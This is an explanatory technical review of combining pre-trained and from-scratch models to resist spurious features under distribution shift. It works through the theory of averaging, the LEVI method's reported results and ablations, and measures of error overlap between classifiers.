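The task has three training examples, and x₁ and x₂ are zero in all of them. Training can therefore change only the last three weights, as in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' theorem. Fitting the examples sets all three to 1. The fine-tuned model keeps its pre-trained weights of 1 on x₁ and x₂, so it uses both the harmful feature x₁ and the useful feature x₂. The from-scratch model has weights of zero on both, so it uses neither.

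To compare the models on new data, let each transferable feature equal y/3, and let x₁ and x₅ each be 1 or −1 at random, independently of each other and of y. The pre-trained model then predicts x₁ + 2y/3, so its error is x₁ − y/3 and its mean squared error is 1 + 1/9, or 1.11. The from-scratch model has the same error with x₅ in place of x₁. Averaging the two models halves the weight of each spurious feature, so the error becomes (x₁ + x₅)/2 − y/3 and the mean squared error falls to 1/2 + 1/9, or 0.61.

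The table also covers Roh and colleagues' own four test points, which use the same values for the transferable features.

| Model | Weights on x₁ to x₅ | Mean squared error, x₁ and x₅ independent | Mean squared error, the paper's four points | Correct sign, x₁ and x₅ independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 50% |
| From scratch | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 50% |
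| Fine-tuned | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 75% |
| Average of pre-trained and from-scratch | ½, ½, 1, ½, ½ | 0.61 | 1.11 | 75% |
| Average of fine-tuned and from-scratch | ½, ½, 1, 1, 1 | 1.28 | 2.28 | 75% |

The correlation between the models' errors explains the third column. It is only 0.1 for the pre-trained and from-scratch models, and comes from the transferable feature that both lack. It is 0.67 for the fine-tuned and from-scratch models, because both rely on x₅. Averaging the fine-tuned and from-scratch models gives an error of 1.28, which is worse than the from-scratch model's 1.11. Even the best weights, which give the fine-tuned model only 10%, would reduce the error only to 1.10. So in this example, the from-scratch model needs to be averaged with a model that has not been exposed to the task's bias.

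On the paper's test points, x₁ and x₅ always have the same value. The pre-trained and from-scratch models therefore make identical predictions, and averaging them changes nothing. For averaging to help, the two models have to learn different spurious features, and those features have to mislead them on different inputs. If ducks on ponds were always brown in the new photographs, a model misled by ponds and one misled by brown feathers would fail on the same ones.

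Much of the average's advantage over the fine-tuned model also comes from making smaller predictions rather than from combining models. The fine-tuned model's predictions are too large because it puts full weight on two features that are pure noise in the new data. Halving those predictions would cut its error from 2 to 0.75. A model that always predicted 0 would have an error of 1, lower than any of the three single models.

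The last column counts only whether each prediction has the right sign, not its size. The fine-tuned model and the average of the pre-trained and from-scratch models tie at 75%, since each is wrong only when both spurious features point the wrong way. The fine-tuned model also beats the pre-trained and from-scratch models individually, which is the opposite of what the example was meant to show. Relying on a second spurious feature increases squared error but doesn't reduce sign accuracy here, because it comes with a third transferable feature and the two spurious features often cancel. Results on ratings therefore may not carry over to classification, even for the same models.

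### Why a pair of classifiers depends on confidence

The classic argument for combining classifiers is that a majority vote is more reliable than a single classifier. If three models for a two-class task are each wrong 30% of the time, independently, a majority vote is wrong only 21.6% of the time. Hansen and Salamon proved in 1990 that the error of the vote approaches zero as more independent models are added, provided that each is right more than half the time. *Popular Ensemble Methods* (2011) notes that the proof's assumptions rarely hold in practice.

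With two models, the argument fails even if their errors are independent, because the vote is tied whenever the models disagree. If a coin toss breaks the tie, the pair's error rate is the mean of the two models' error rates, so it is never lower than the better model's. Averaging can beat the better model only by taking into account how confident each model is.

Suppose that out of 100 images, both models are right on 60, only model A on 20, only model B on 10, and neither on 10. Model A alone gets 80 right. Averaging the models' probabilities or logits keeps the 60 that both get right, because a class ranked first by both models is also ranked first in their average. On the 30 images where only one model is right, the average tends to follow the more confident model. Leaving aside the images that both get wrong, the average beats A only if it follows the right model on more than 20 of those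 30. This requires the models to be less confident when they are wrong. A model that is confidently wrong on new data can make the average less accurate than the other model alone, even if it is right on many images that the other gets wrong.

A version of the ambiguity decomposition does hold for *cross-entropy*, the usual training loss for classifiers, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) shows that when two models' logits are averaged, the combined loss equals the models' mean loss minus a measure of their disagreement that does not depend on the labels. Suppose that in a two-class task, one model gives the correct class a probability of 90% and the other model gives it 20%. Averaging their logits gives 60%, for a loss of 0.51. This is lower than the two models' mean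 loss of 0.86 but higher than the first model's loss of 0.11.

For plain accuracy, Wood and colleagues prove that no such formula exists. How disagreement affects the number of errors always depends on the true labels, and disagreement can increase errors. Counting how often two classifiers disagree on unlabelled data therefore cannot show whether combining them will help.

### How two wrong models can give a right answer

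The example above set aside the images that both models get wrong. With three or more classes, averaging the models can correct some of these errors as well. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the task of distinguishing dogs, cows and camels. In the training photographs, dogs are black and stand on floors, cows have dotted coats and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand. One model uses the animal's shape and the background, while the other uses its shape and fur. Both then classify a photograph of a brown dog on grass.

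| Logits | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model using shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Model using shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The grass misleads the first model and the brown fur misleads the second. But both give some support to "dog", and because their wrong answers differ, "dog" ranks first in the average. If the brown dog were on sand, both models would answer "camel", and so would the average. Averaging also can't correct two wrong models when there are only two classes, because both models must have chosen the same wrong class.

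Lin and colleagues first noticed the effect in real photographs. They compared CLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, and a third model made by averaging the weights of those two. On the OOD collections, the averaged model was right on a substantial number of images that both original models got wrong. It was wrong where both were right on only about 0.5% of images. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, the net gain from these two groups was larger than the averaged model's total lead over the better original model. The averaged model must therefore have done worse than that model on images that only one of the originals got right, which Lin and colleagues attribute to overconfidence in the fine-tuned model. This evidence is about weight averaging, though, and neither original model was trained from scratch.

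### A theory of pooled spurious features

To explain the effect, Lin and colleagues analyse a simplified three-class task in which each feature counts as one vote for a class. Votes from transferable features are always correct. Votes from spurious features are correct in the training data, but in new data each one has a probability p of being reassigned at random to one of the three classes. A larger p means a bigger shift from the training data.

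In Proposition 1, each model uses two transferable and three spurious features, and the two models share none. Given a photograph of a dog, each model's two transferable features always vote for "dog". One model alone is wrong if all three of its spurious features vote for "cow" or all three vote for "camel", and it is tied if they split two to one between those classes. The combined model has four certain votes for "dog", so at least four of its six spurious features must vote for the same wrong class even to tie.

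At p = 0.9, the pair's accuracy is 97.3%. The proposition as printed gives each single model's accuracy as 91.9%, but its proof gives 86.5%, which matches the paper's simulations. By the corrected figure, combining the models removes four-fifths of a single model's errors.

The theory assumes that a feature's new meaning applies to a whole dataset, for example one where dogs usually appear on grass. Those accuracies are therefore averages over many possible new datasets. A pair of models is less likely than a single model to fail on a new dataset, but if enough of the spurious features found in one class now indicate other classes, the pair will misclassify almost every example of that class.

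Proposition 2 extends this to any number of features. When there are many, a model's accuracy rises with the score

t = ((1 − p)s + v) / √s,

where v is its number of transferable features and s its number of spurious ones. The top line is the correct class's average lead over a given wrong class, and the bottom line reflects how much that lead varies. If two models have the same v and s, and a fraction ρ of their spurious features are shared, the pair's score is

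t × √(2 / (1 + ρ)).

The overlap ρ has the same role as the error correlation r in the squared-error formula, where averaging two equally good models multiplies the RMSE by √((1 + r)/2). The score rises by 41% with no overlap, by 15% when half the features are shared, and not at all with complete overlap. In a simulation of the small example, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 94.0% when the two models shared one transferable and one spurious feature.

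The formula also shows when adding a weak second model does harm. Lin and colleagues take p = 0.9 and a model with five transferable and 20 spurious features, whose score is 1.57. Adding a model with 20 other spurious features and no transferable ones lowers the score to 1.42. If the second model had one transferable feature, the pair would be slightly better than the first model alone. With four, the models' simulated accuracies were 94.0% and 89.4% separately and 97.8% together. A clearly weaker model can therefore help, but only if it has learned something that carries over to new data, so a small network that has learned only shortcuts would not qualify.

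### Testing the theory with coloured patches

Lin and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits with 32 coloured patches added. In training, every patch's colour matched the digit, so each patch was a separate spurious feature. In the new images, each patch took a random colour with probability p. They trained two small networks of the same design from different random starting weights and averaged their outputs. They repeated the experiment with all 32 patches in each image sharing one colour, which left only one spurious feature to learn.

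| p | Separate colours: better network | Separate colours: average | Single colour: better network | Single colour: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96.1% | 98.1% | 55.0% | 54.9% |
| 0.7 | 71.8% | 78.6% | 37.6% | 37.4% |
| 0.9 | 26.6% | 29.3% | 19.5% | 19.3% |

As the theory predicts, averaging helped only when the networks could learn different features. Adding more networks increased the benefit. At p = 0.8, one network scored 49.3% on the images with separate colours, two scored 56.0% and sixteen scored 64.9%. With a single colour, even sixteen networks were no better than one.

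These networks started from random weights and had the same training data, so chance differences between training runs were enough to produce the gain. The experiment does not show that pairing a pre-trained model with one trained from scratch would produce a larger gain.

In the single-colour version, a model that used only the colour would score 55%, 37% and 19% at the three values of p, almost exactly what the networks scored. The networks had learned almost nothing about the shapes of the digits, so the improvement in the version with separate colours probably came mostly from pooling spurious features.

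Pooling works there because the spurious features are still somewhat informative. At p = 0.7, a patch has the correct digit's colour 37% of the time and any particular wrong digit's colour only 7% of the time, so a model does better when it uses more patches. Lin and colleagues' theory likewise assumes that spurious features can become unreliable but not systematically misleading. It also assumes that each one changes independently. A shift that reverses a correlation breaks the first assumption. If every spurious feature in the small example indicated "cow" for dogs, one model would be wrong by three votes to two and the pair by six votes to four. The second assumption fails when one change, such as nightfall, alters colour, background and texture together.

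### What changes with larger ensembles

Later theory is mostly about votes among many models. In *When are ensembles really effective?*, Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023) define the *disagreement-error ratio* (DER) as the average rate of disagreement between two members of an ensemble, divided by the members' average error rate. They prove that the fraction of this average error removed by a majority vote is at most the DER and, in a two-class task, at least the DER minus 1. If the members in a two-class task are wrong 20% of the time on average and disagree 30% of the time, the DER is 1.5, so voting at least halves the error. If they disagree only 4% of the time, the DER is 0.2, and voting can remove at most a fifth of the error.

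The proof requires the ensemble to be *competent*, which roughly means that narrow majorities are right at least as often as they are wrong. Theisen and colleagues found that this condition held across a range of tasks and models. *OxEnsemble* (2025), a method for fair classification with little data, uses the same bounds. However, two equally weighted models can't meet the condition unless they are always both right or both wrong, because any other case is a tie. The bounds also compare the ensemble's vote with its average member, so they don't guarantee that the ensemble beats its best member.

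The experiments are still relevant to choosing a partner. Theisen and colleagues fine-tuned 25 separately pre-trained BERT models on seven language tasks. The DER was below 1 on every task, and voting brought little improvement. They found the same pattern in other networks large enough to fit their training data perfectly. Adding a second fine-tuned model may therefore help little, and a different kind of partner could do better.

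However, choosing a second model only because it differs from the first can make the ensemble worse. Wood and colleagues compared an ensemble of small networks with an ensemble of larger ones on handwritten digits. The small networks disagreed with one another much more, but the ensemble of larger networks had the lower loss because its members were better individually.

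## How does LEVI join the two models, and what did it find?

The averaging results in the previous section apply to models trained separately. LEVI, Roh and colleagues' method, instead trains the small from-scratch network as part of a larger system. It also uses several layers of the large model rather than only the last. Either change could improve predictions on its own, so a good overall score for LEVI doesn't show that the small network helped.

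### One film rating, step by step

One record in the film data shows that user 138, a doctor, gave 4 stars to *One Flew Over the Cuckoo's Nest*. LEVI processes it in four steps:

1. The large model, a 60-million-parameter version of T5x, reads the record as a sentence. Each layer of the model turns the sentence into a new set of numbers, and LEVI keeps the results from several layers, h₁ to hₙ.
2. The small network looks up the numbers it has learned for this user and this film and passes them through two hidden layers, with 512 and 256 units. Its output is s.
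3. For each of the chosen layers, LEVI places hⱼ and s end to end and feeds them to an *adapting layer*, a further small network with one hidden layer of 256 units.
4. Each adapting layer makes its own prediction of the rating, ŷ⁽ʲ⁾.

Training minimises the average error over all m training records and all n adapting layers:

L = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓ(yᵢ, ŷᵢ⁽ʲ⁾),

where ℓ is the error of a single prediction. Suppose there are three adapting layers, ℓ is squared error, and the predictions for this record are 3, 3.5 and 5 stars. The squared errors are 1, 0.25 and 1, so the record's loss is 0.75. The average of the three predictions is 3.83, with a squared error of only 0.03. Training therefore pushes every adapting layer to be accurate by itself, and any benefit from averaging their predictions comes on top.

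The same s goes to every adapting layer, so the small network learns from the errors of all of them. Because it never has to predict a rating alone, as a separately trained model would, it can specialise in whatever the large model's layers miss.

LEVI uses several layers because early layers of a network tend to hold general information, while later ones tend to hold information specific to the training task. Roh and colleagues checked this by attaching a small classifier to one layer at a time. Later layers tended to give lower error on familiar data, while early layers tended to give lower error on unfamiliar data. The standard loss weights all the adapting layers equally, but a user could give the early ones more weight.

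For images, the large model is ViT-base, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. The small model is the four-layer convolutional network mentioned earlier. In both versions, the added parts are much smaller than a second large model would be.

The LEVI paper presents a frozen large model as the basic design, but its main results come from joining the from-scratch network to a large model with half of its transformer layers trained on the task. That large model has therefore had some exposure to any bias in the task's data.

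### Does joint training cancel spurious features?

Roh and colleagues expect the combination to weaken spurious features because neither model has learned the other's spurious features. But the adapting layers are trained only on the task's data, and the loss doesn't favour features that will still work on new data.

The five-feature example from the previous section shows the difficulty. Suppose LEVI had a single adapting layer, which multiplied the frozen pre-trained model's prediction by a number α and added the output of a small linear network. In the training examples, x₁ and x₂ are zero, so the pre-trained model's prediction is simply x₃. Fitting the examples requires a total weight of 1 on each of x₃, x₄ and x₅. Only the small network can supply x₄ and x₅, but either part can supply x₃. Every value of α therefore fits the training data perfectly, provided that the small network makes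 up the difference. On new data where the two spurious features vary independently, the mean squared error is

α² + 1 + (1 − α)²/9.

The error is 1.11 when α is 0, as for the from-scratch model, and 2 when α is 1, as for the fine-tuned model. The best value of α only lowers the error to 1.10. Averaging pre-trained and from-scratch models that were trained separately gave 0.61, because it halved the weight on x₅, the spurious feature in the task's data. Joint training restores the full weight because that reduces the training error.

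This calculation shows that having two sources of features doesn't automatically cancel the spurious ones. It doesn't predict the results of a real LEVI network, which isn't linear.

Roh and colleagues tested LEVI on artificial data with a non-linear network. One spurious feature predicted the label in the pre-training data, a different one predicted it in the task's data, and a transferable feature predicted it everywhere. On test data where only the transferable feature was informative, LEVI's accuracy was 75.5%, compared with 68.9% for the fine-tuned model and 69.5% for the from-scratch model. The test did not include a plain average of the pre-trained and from-scratch models, so it doesn't show whether LEVI's more elaborate design was necessary.

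### Results on film and product ratings

The main experiments used four datasets. Two contain ratings:

- MovieLens has 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users, with the same split between familiar and unfamiliar genres as before.
- Amazon Review has product ratings from 1 to 5. The models trained on book ratings from the first four years, using only the customer's number and the product's title and number. One OOD test used book ratings from the most recent year. The other used seven different kinds of product: watches, toys, sports goods, music, jewellery, furniture and baby products.

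The researchers ran every method three times and chose settings such as the learning rate using only familiar data, so they did not tune LEVI to the OOD tests. The table gives the average RMSE, where lower is better. The weight average in the last baseline row is a method called WiSE-FT.

| Method | Films, ID | Films, OOD | Books, ID | Later books, OOD | Other products, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
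| Fine-tuned T5x | 1.175 | 1.268 | 1.386 | 1.543 | 2.029 |
| Half-tuned T5x | 1.230 | 1.297 | 1.436 | 1.529 | 1.862 |
| Linear probing | 1.226 | 1.218 | 1.453 | 1.529 | 1.759 |
| From-scratch T5x | 1.175 | 1.291 | 1.410 | 1.532 | 1.494 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 1.163 | 1.357 | 1.407 | 1.503 | 1.669 |
| Output average of fine-tuned and linear-probed, after calibration | 1.072 | 1.127 | 1.374 | 1.498 | 1.752 |
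| Output average of fine-tuned and from-scratch | 1.058 | 1.159 | 1.333 | 1.504 | 1.521 |
| Weight average of fine-tuned and pre-trained | 1.177 | 1.253 | 1.336 | 1.517 | 2.515 |
| LEVI | 0.932 | 1.065 | 1.095 | 1.310 | 1.298 |

LEVI had the lowest error in every column. Compared with the best baseline in each OOD test, its error was about 6% lower on films and about 13% lower on both later books and other products. It also had the lowest error on all seven kinds of product and on all twelve film genres except documentaries, where its error was 1.267 and the calibrated average's was 1.221.

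Much of LEVI's improvement also appeared on familiar data. Its error was lower than that of the fine-tuned T5x by 21% on familiar films and 16% on unfamiliar ones. For books, the reductions were 21% on familiar books and 15% on later ones. In both cases, the difference between ID and OOD error was larger for LEVI than for the fine-tuned model. The OOD gain exceeded the ID gain only on other products, where OOD error was 36% lower. LEVI would still be the better choice for recommending films, but the film and later-book results suggest a generally better model rather than one that is unusually robust to change.

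The large-model baselines were also weak. Always guessing the mean of all 100,000 MovieLens ratings, about 3.5 stars, gives an RMSE of about 1.13 over those ratings. The fine-tuned T5x scored 1.175 on familiar genres. On other products, it did worse than a model that always answered 3, whose RMSE can't exceed 2 because no rating is more than two stars from 3. A language model of this size evidently got little from customer and product numbers written as text, so beating it by a wide margin was not especially difficult.

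The baseline closest to LEVI's idea averages the outputs of a fine-tuned model and one trained from scratch. On other products, this average cut the fine-tuned model's error from 2.029 to 1.521, but the from-scratch model alone scored 1.494, so adding the much weaker fine-tuned model slightly harmed it. The baseline's from-scratch model is the full-size T5x, while LEVI uses a small network, so the two methods differ in both the second model and how it is joined to the first.

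A further experiment varied how much of the large model inside LEVI had been trained on the task.

| T5x inside LEVI | Films, ID | Films, OOD | Books, ID | Later books, OOD | Other products, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.944 | 1.104 | 1.109 | 1.296 | 1.275 |
| Half-tuned | 0.932 | 1.065 | 1.095 | 1.310 | 1.298 |
| Fully fine-tuned | 0.927 | 1.085 | 1.093 | 1.318 | 1.524 |

More training on the task slightly lowered the error on familiar data. On both Amazon shifts, the frozen model did best, and full fine-tuning did especially badly on other products. This fits the earlier argument that a from-scratch network needs to be paired with a model that hasn't had the same exposure to the task's bias, although the half-tuned model did best on films.

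### When does a from-scratch model beat a fine-tuned one?

LEVI starts from the fact that a fine-tuned model can do worse on new data than one trained from scratch, as happened on other products. This also happens outside recommendations. *Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models* (2026) tests models that predict the properties of molecules. It compares ordinary fine-tuning with *multi-task fine-tuning*, which trains a model on extra tasks alongside the main one. On unfamiliar molecules, the ordinary fine-tuned model was 8.7% worse than a from-scratch model at predicting the dipole moment, a measure of how unevenly charge is spread, and 3.8% worse at predicting one of the electron energy levels.

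These two properties were exceptions, however. Overall, fine-tuning improved OOD accuracy by a little under 8% compared with training from scratch. Multi-task fine-tuning raised the improvement to 17.1%, nearly the same as its improvement on familiar molecules. It did this without a second model trained from scratch, so adding one is not the only remedy where fine-tuning fails.

The pattern also disappears when language matters to the task. In another Amazon experiment, Roh and colleagues let the models read the text of the reviews. The fine-tuned T5x then had an OOD error of 0.802, well below the from-scratch model's 1.089. LEVI still did best, with 0.691, followed by the calibrated average at 0.727. LEVI's advantage therefore doesn't depend on fine-tuning being worse than training from scratch, so the mechanism in the paper's theory, cancelling inherited faults, is less likely to explain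 the whole gain.

### Results on images

The other two datasets contain images. The first contains retina photographs, which the models graded from 0 to 4 for the severity of eye damage from diabetes. The models trained on high-resolution photographs, and the OOD test used low-resolution ones. For the second, the models trained on ImageNet-Sketch, and the OOD tests were ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNetV2. The table gives accuracy in percent, so higher is better here.

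| Method | Retina, ID | Retina, OOD | Sketches, ID | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ViT | 78.6 | 74.2 | 83.1 | 1.9 | 33.6 | 29.4 |
| Half-tuned ViT | 77.0 | 73.6 | 81.5 | 4.5 | 38.5 | 43.6 |
| Linear probing | 74.8 | 71.2 | 66.5 | 8.6 | 35.6 | 50.3 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 78.8 | 73.8 | 81.4 | 4.4 | 36.9 | 43.4 |
| Calibrated output average | 78.2 | 74.2 | 84.2 | 5.2 | 40.0 | 45.7 |
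| Weight average | 78.4 | 74.4 | 82.7 | 5.2 | 43.4 | 47.8 |
| LEVI | 78.6 | 75.2 | 83.3 | 5.3 | 45.9 | 49.7 |

On low-resolution retina photographs, LEVI was about 0.8 points more accurate than the next best method, a small gain but larger than the variation between runs. On the ImageNet collections, its average OOD accuracy was 33.6%, compared with 32.1% for the weight average and 21.6% for the fine-tuned model. LEVI's accuracy on familiar sketches was almost the same as the fine-tuned model's, so unlike in the film results, it improved on new data without a similar gain on old data.

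LEVI was the best method on only one of the three ImageNet collections, ImageNet-R. Linear probing was far behind on sketches but best on ImageNet-A and ImageNetV2, probably because these two consist of photographs, which were common in the large model's pre-training data. Fine-tuning on black-and-white sketches seems to have damaged the model's knowledge of photographs, and methods that changed the model less preserved more of it. LEVI's main runs used a half-tuned ViT, which on its own was 7 points more accurate on these collections than the fully fine-tuned one. LEVI was about 5 points more accurate than the half-tuned model.

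How much of that came from the small convolutional network is unknown. There is no from-scratch baseline for images, because vision transformers are hard to train from random weights on so little data, and no version of LEVI without the small network. The clearest comparison starts with a ViT tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small number of added parameters. Putting that ViT inside LEVI raised its average accuracy on the three ImageNet collections from 22.1% to 25.6%, but this added both the adapting layers and the small network.

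Other research suggests that using several layers of one model can bring gains without a second model. Ciernik, Morik and colleagues, in *Attentive Multi-Layer Fusion for Vision Transformers*, cite two earlier methods, DINOv2 and Head2Toe, in which a classifier that read several layers of a network beat one that read only the last. *LE-GDA* (2026) combines layers of a single CLIP model when labelled examples are few. With 16 examples per class, this raised mean accuracy from 78.01% to 79.54% across eleven datasets and four versions of CLIP, and it helped in 36 of the 44 combinations. These studies mostly test ordinary accuracy rather than robustness, but they make it risky to credit LEVI's image results to a four-layer network trained only on sketches or retina photographs.

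### A later test on a vision-language model

No independent team seems to have repeated the original experiments. The only later comparison appears to be in *CARPE* (Lee, Cai and Zhao, 2026), a paper on a rival method. Lee, Cai and Zhao tried to improve image classification in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. In LLaVA, a CLIP-based encoder turns the picture into numbers, an adapter converts them into a form a language model can use, and the language model writes the answer.

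CARPE lets the model use the encoder's output directly, combining it with the language model's output using weights that depend on the question's wording. The researchers trained CARPE on ImageNet mixed with general questions about images and compared it with several alternatives, including a version of LEVI.

| Model | ImageNet (ID) | Caltech101 (OOD) | Flowers102 (OOD) | Food101 (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
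| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 26.4% | 55.4% | 6.7% | 29.5% |
| Fine-tuned on ImageNet | 78.0% | 54.4% | 6.7% | 22.9% |
| WiSE-FT | 48.1% | 56.2% | 6.6% | 26.9% |
| LEVI, adapted | 73.3% | 43.5% | 3.7% | 20.8% |
| CARPE | 73.4% | 60.4% | 15.4% | 32.7% |

The LEVI version greatly improved accuracy on ImageNet but reduced it on all three OOD collections, where it was less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning. On seven broader tests of visual question answering, its average score fell from 68.6 to 66.2, while fine-tuning lowered the score to 64.7.

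This comparison is poor evidence about pairing a pre-trained model with a from-scratch one, because Lee and colleagues replaced the from-scratch model with the output of LLaVA's adapter. They also attached the adapting layers to only the last five layers of the language model, whereas in the original tests the early layers tended to help on unfamiliar data. LLaVA also writes its answers word by word instead of choosing from a fixed list or predicting a rating. The comparison does show that layer-wise joining can reduce OOD accuracy when the second source of features is poorly chosen. Lee and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the adapter, whose output has already lost some visual detail. Zhe Zhao is the last author of both papers, so the comparison may not be independent of the original team.

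### What does the small network contribute?

The best evidence is an ablation, in which Roh and colleagues removed parts of LEVI and measured the effect. It covers film ratings and the change from earlier to later books. In the table, "small network" is the two-layer network inside LEVI, and "several heads" means making several predictions and averaging them.

| Model | Films, ID | Films, OOD | Books, ID | Later books, OOD |
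|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned T5x | 1.175 | 1.268 | 1.386 | 1.543 |
| Average of two fine-tuned T5x models | 1.103 | 1.178 | 1.362 | 1.531 |
| Average of fine-tuned T5x and small network | 1.035 | 1.163 | 1.272 | 1.455 |
| T5x with adapting layers, no small network | 1.125 | 1.142 | 1.137 | 1.285 |
| Small network alone | 1.003 | 1.158 | 1.104 | 1.326 |
| Small network alone, several heads | 1.001 | 1.121 | 1.102 | 1.319 |
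| LEVI | 0.932 | 1.065 | 1.095 | 1.310 |

The small network alone beat the fine-tuned T5x on both books and films. Averaging the two models' predictions gave a higher error than using the small network alone, although on unfamiliar films the difference is far smaller than the variation between runs.

However, the average's error on familiar books is 1.272, which is higher than 1.245, the mean of its two members' errors. Averaging numerical ratings can't produce that result, because under the squared-error formula from the previous section, the two members' errors would need a correlation of 1.09, and the maximum is 1. The figures for later books are impossible in the same way. Either the average used different models from those in the other rows, or the researchers combined the models by some other rule.

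The models may have treated the five star ratings as separate classes, since the paper describes adapting T5x's last layer for classification. Suppose the true rating is 4. One model gives 1 star a probability of 45% and 4 stars 55%, while the other gives 1 star 45% and 5 stars 55%. Separately, they would answer 4 and 5, missing by 0 and 1. But 1 star has the highest average probability, so together they would answer 1 and miss by 3. If the researchers combined the models in a similar way, a plain average of numerical ratings would have scored 1.245 or better on familiar books. For that average to beat the small network alone, the correlation between the two models' errors would still have had to be below about 0.57.

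The ablation also roughly compares a from-scratch partner with a second fine-tuned model. On unfamiliar films, averaging two fine-tuned T5x models reduced the error from 1.268 to 1.178, while averaging a fine-tuned T5x with a full-size from-scratch T5x reduced it to 1.159. The second fine-tuned model therefore gave more than four-fifths of the improvement that the from-scratch partner did, and the remaining difference is about as large as the variation between runs. On later books, the from-scratch partner had a clearer advantage, with an error of 1.504 against 1.531, but neither pair improved much on the single fine-tuned model's 1.543.

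Comparing LEVI with the version without the small network is the most direct way to measure that network's contribution. On films, adding the small network reduced the error from 1.125 to 0.932 for familiar genres and from 1.142 to 1.065 for unfamiliar ones. On familiar books, the reduction was smaller, from 1.137 to 1.095. On later books, adding it raised the error from 1.285 to 1.310, an increase larger than the variation between runs.

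Removing the large model instead gave similar results. On unfamiliar films, the small network with several heads scored 1.121, compared with LEVI's 1.065. With a frozen T5x, LEVI scored 1.104, and its lead over the small network alone was within the variation between runs. On books, LEVI was less than 1% better than the small network with several heads in both columns.

Roh and colleagues conclude that every component contributes to the results. Their film results support this, since LEVI clearly beat both the version without the small network and the small network alone. On books, either of these did about as well as LEVI, and on later books the best model had no part trained from scratch. On other products, where LEVI's gain was largest, the paper tests neither, so the gain could have come from the small network, the extra layers or both.

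Even the film result doesn't show that training from scratch caused the benefit. The small network differs from T5x in its design as well as its training history, because it has separate numbers for every user and film. Replacing it with a small transformer trained from scratch and given the same input sentences as T5x would separate the two explanations. LEVI would keep its advantage on unfamiliar films if the benefit came from the different training history, and lose it if the benefit came from the small network's design.

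## How different are the errors of models with different training histories?

The LEVI results give only each model's overall error, so they don't show how often two models fail on different inputs. Other researchers have compared models input by input and found that a pre-trained model and a from-scratch model can make quite different mistakes, especially if the pre-trained one has had no training on the task. Large pre-trained models, however, make many of the same mistakes as one another.

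### Counting shared errors

Consider again the two classifiers from the earlier example, which labelled 100 images:

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 60 | 20 |
| Model A wrong | 10 | 10 |

Researchers use several measures of how alike such errors are:

- **Error inconsistency** is the share of inputs on which exactly one model is wrong, here 20 + 10 = 30%.
- **Error consistency** corrects for chance. The two models are both right or both wrong on 70% of the images. With accuracies of 80% and 70% and unrelated errors, that figure would be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. Error consistency is the excess over chance, divided by the largest possible excess: (0.70 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.21.
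- **The Q-statistic** is (60 × 10 − 20 × 10) / (60 × 10 + 20 × 10) = 0.5. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if one model's errors include all of the other's.
- **Agreement when both are wrong** is how often the models give the same wrong answer on the 10 images that both get wrong. The table doesn't record this, but if they chose the same wrong class on 6 of the 10, it would be 60%.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) explains that without the correction for chance, accurate models would look alike merely because they are accurate. Two models with unrelated errors that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of inputs, compared with 50% of inputs if each is right half the time.

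Error inconsistency can also be misleading when one model is much worse than the other. Suppose model B is right on only 50 images, and model A is right on all of those and 30 more. Exactly one model is wrong on 30 images, as before, but B now corrects none of A's errors. The Q-statistic reflects this by rising to 1, but it can also be close to 1 when the models differ usefully. If both models are right on 80 images, each alone is right on 5 and neither is right on 10, Q is 0.94, but the error correlation is only 0.61.

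### Same accuracy, different training

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) provide the most direct evidence on training history in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*. They examined 82 image classifiers, using a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on ImageNet, about 76% accurate, as the reference. For the main comparison, they kept only models that were 74% to 78% accurate, so that differences in error overlap would not simply reflect differences in accuracy. They adjusted each model's confidence to match how often it was right, then averaged its outputs with those of the ResNet-50.

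| Main difference from the ResNet-50 | Models | Exactly one model wrong | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights only | 1 | 8.5% | 77.3% |
| Training settings | 26 | 8.5–11.3% | 76.7–77.5% |
| Architecture | 17 | 10.3–14.7% | 77.5–79.7% |
| Training objective | 2 | 12.5–12.8% | 77.9–78.4% |
| Training dataset | 4 | 12.5–23.0% | 79.7–83.4% |

The reference model did best when paired with ALIGN, a model pre-trained on captioned web images and used zero-shot. ALIGN alone was 75.5% accurate, and the pair reached 83.4%. Adding a second ResNet-50 instead raised accuracy by only about one point. ALIGN's errors also overlapped less with the reference model's, with an error consistency of 0.37, compared with roughly 0.77 for the second ResNet-50.

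When the two models disagreed, the average was also right more often in pairs with less overlap. The figures imply that when only one model was right, the average was right roughly 60% of the time with two ResNet-50s and 80% of the time with ALIGN. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues attribute this to confidence. When only CLIP or only the ResNet-50 was right, the correct model tended to be more confident. CLIP was stronger on human-made objects and the ResNet-50 on animals and other natural subjects. The average was also right on some images that both models got wrong, about 7% of them when the ResNet-50 was paired with CLIP and 1% when it was paired with another ResNet-50.

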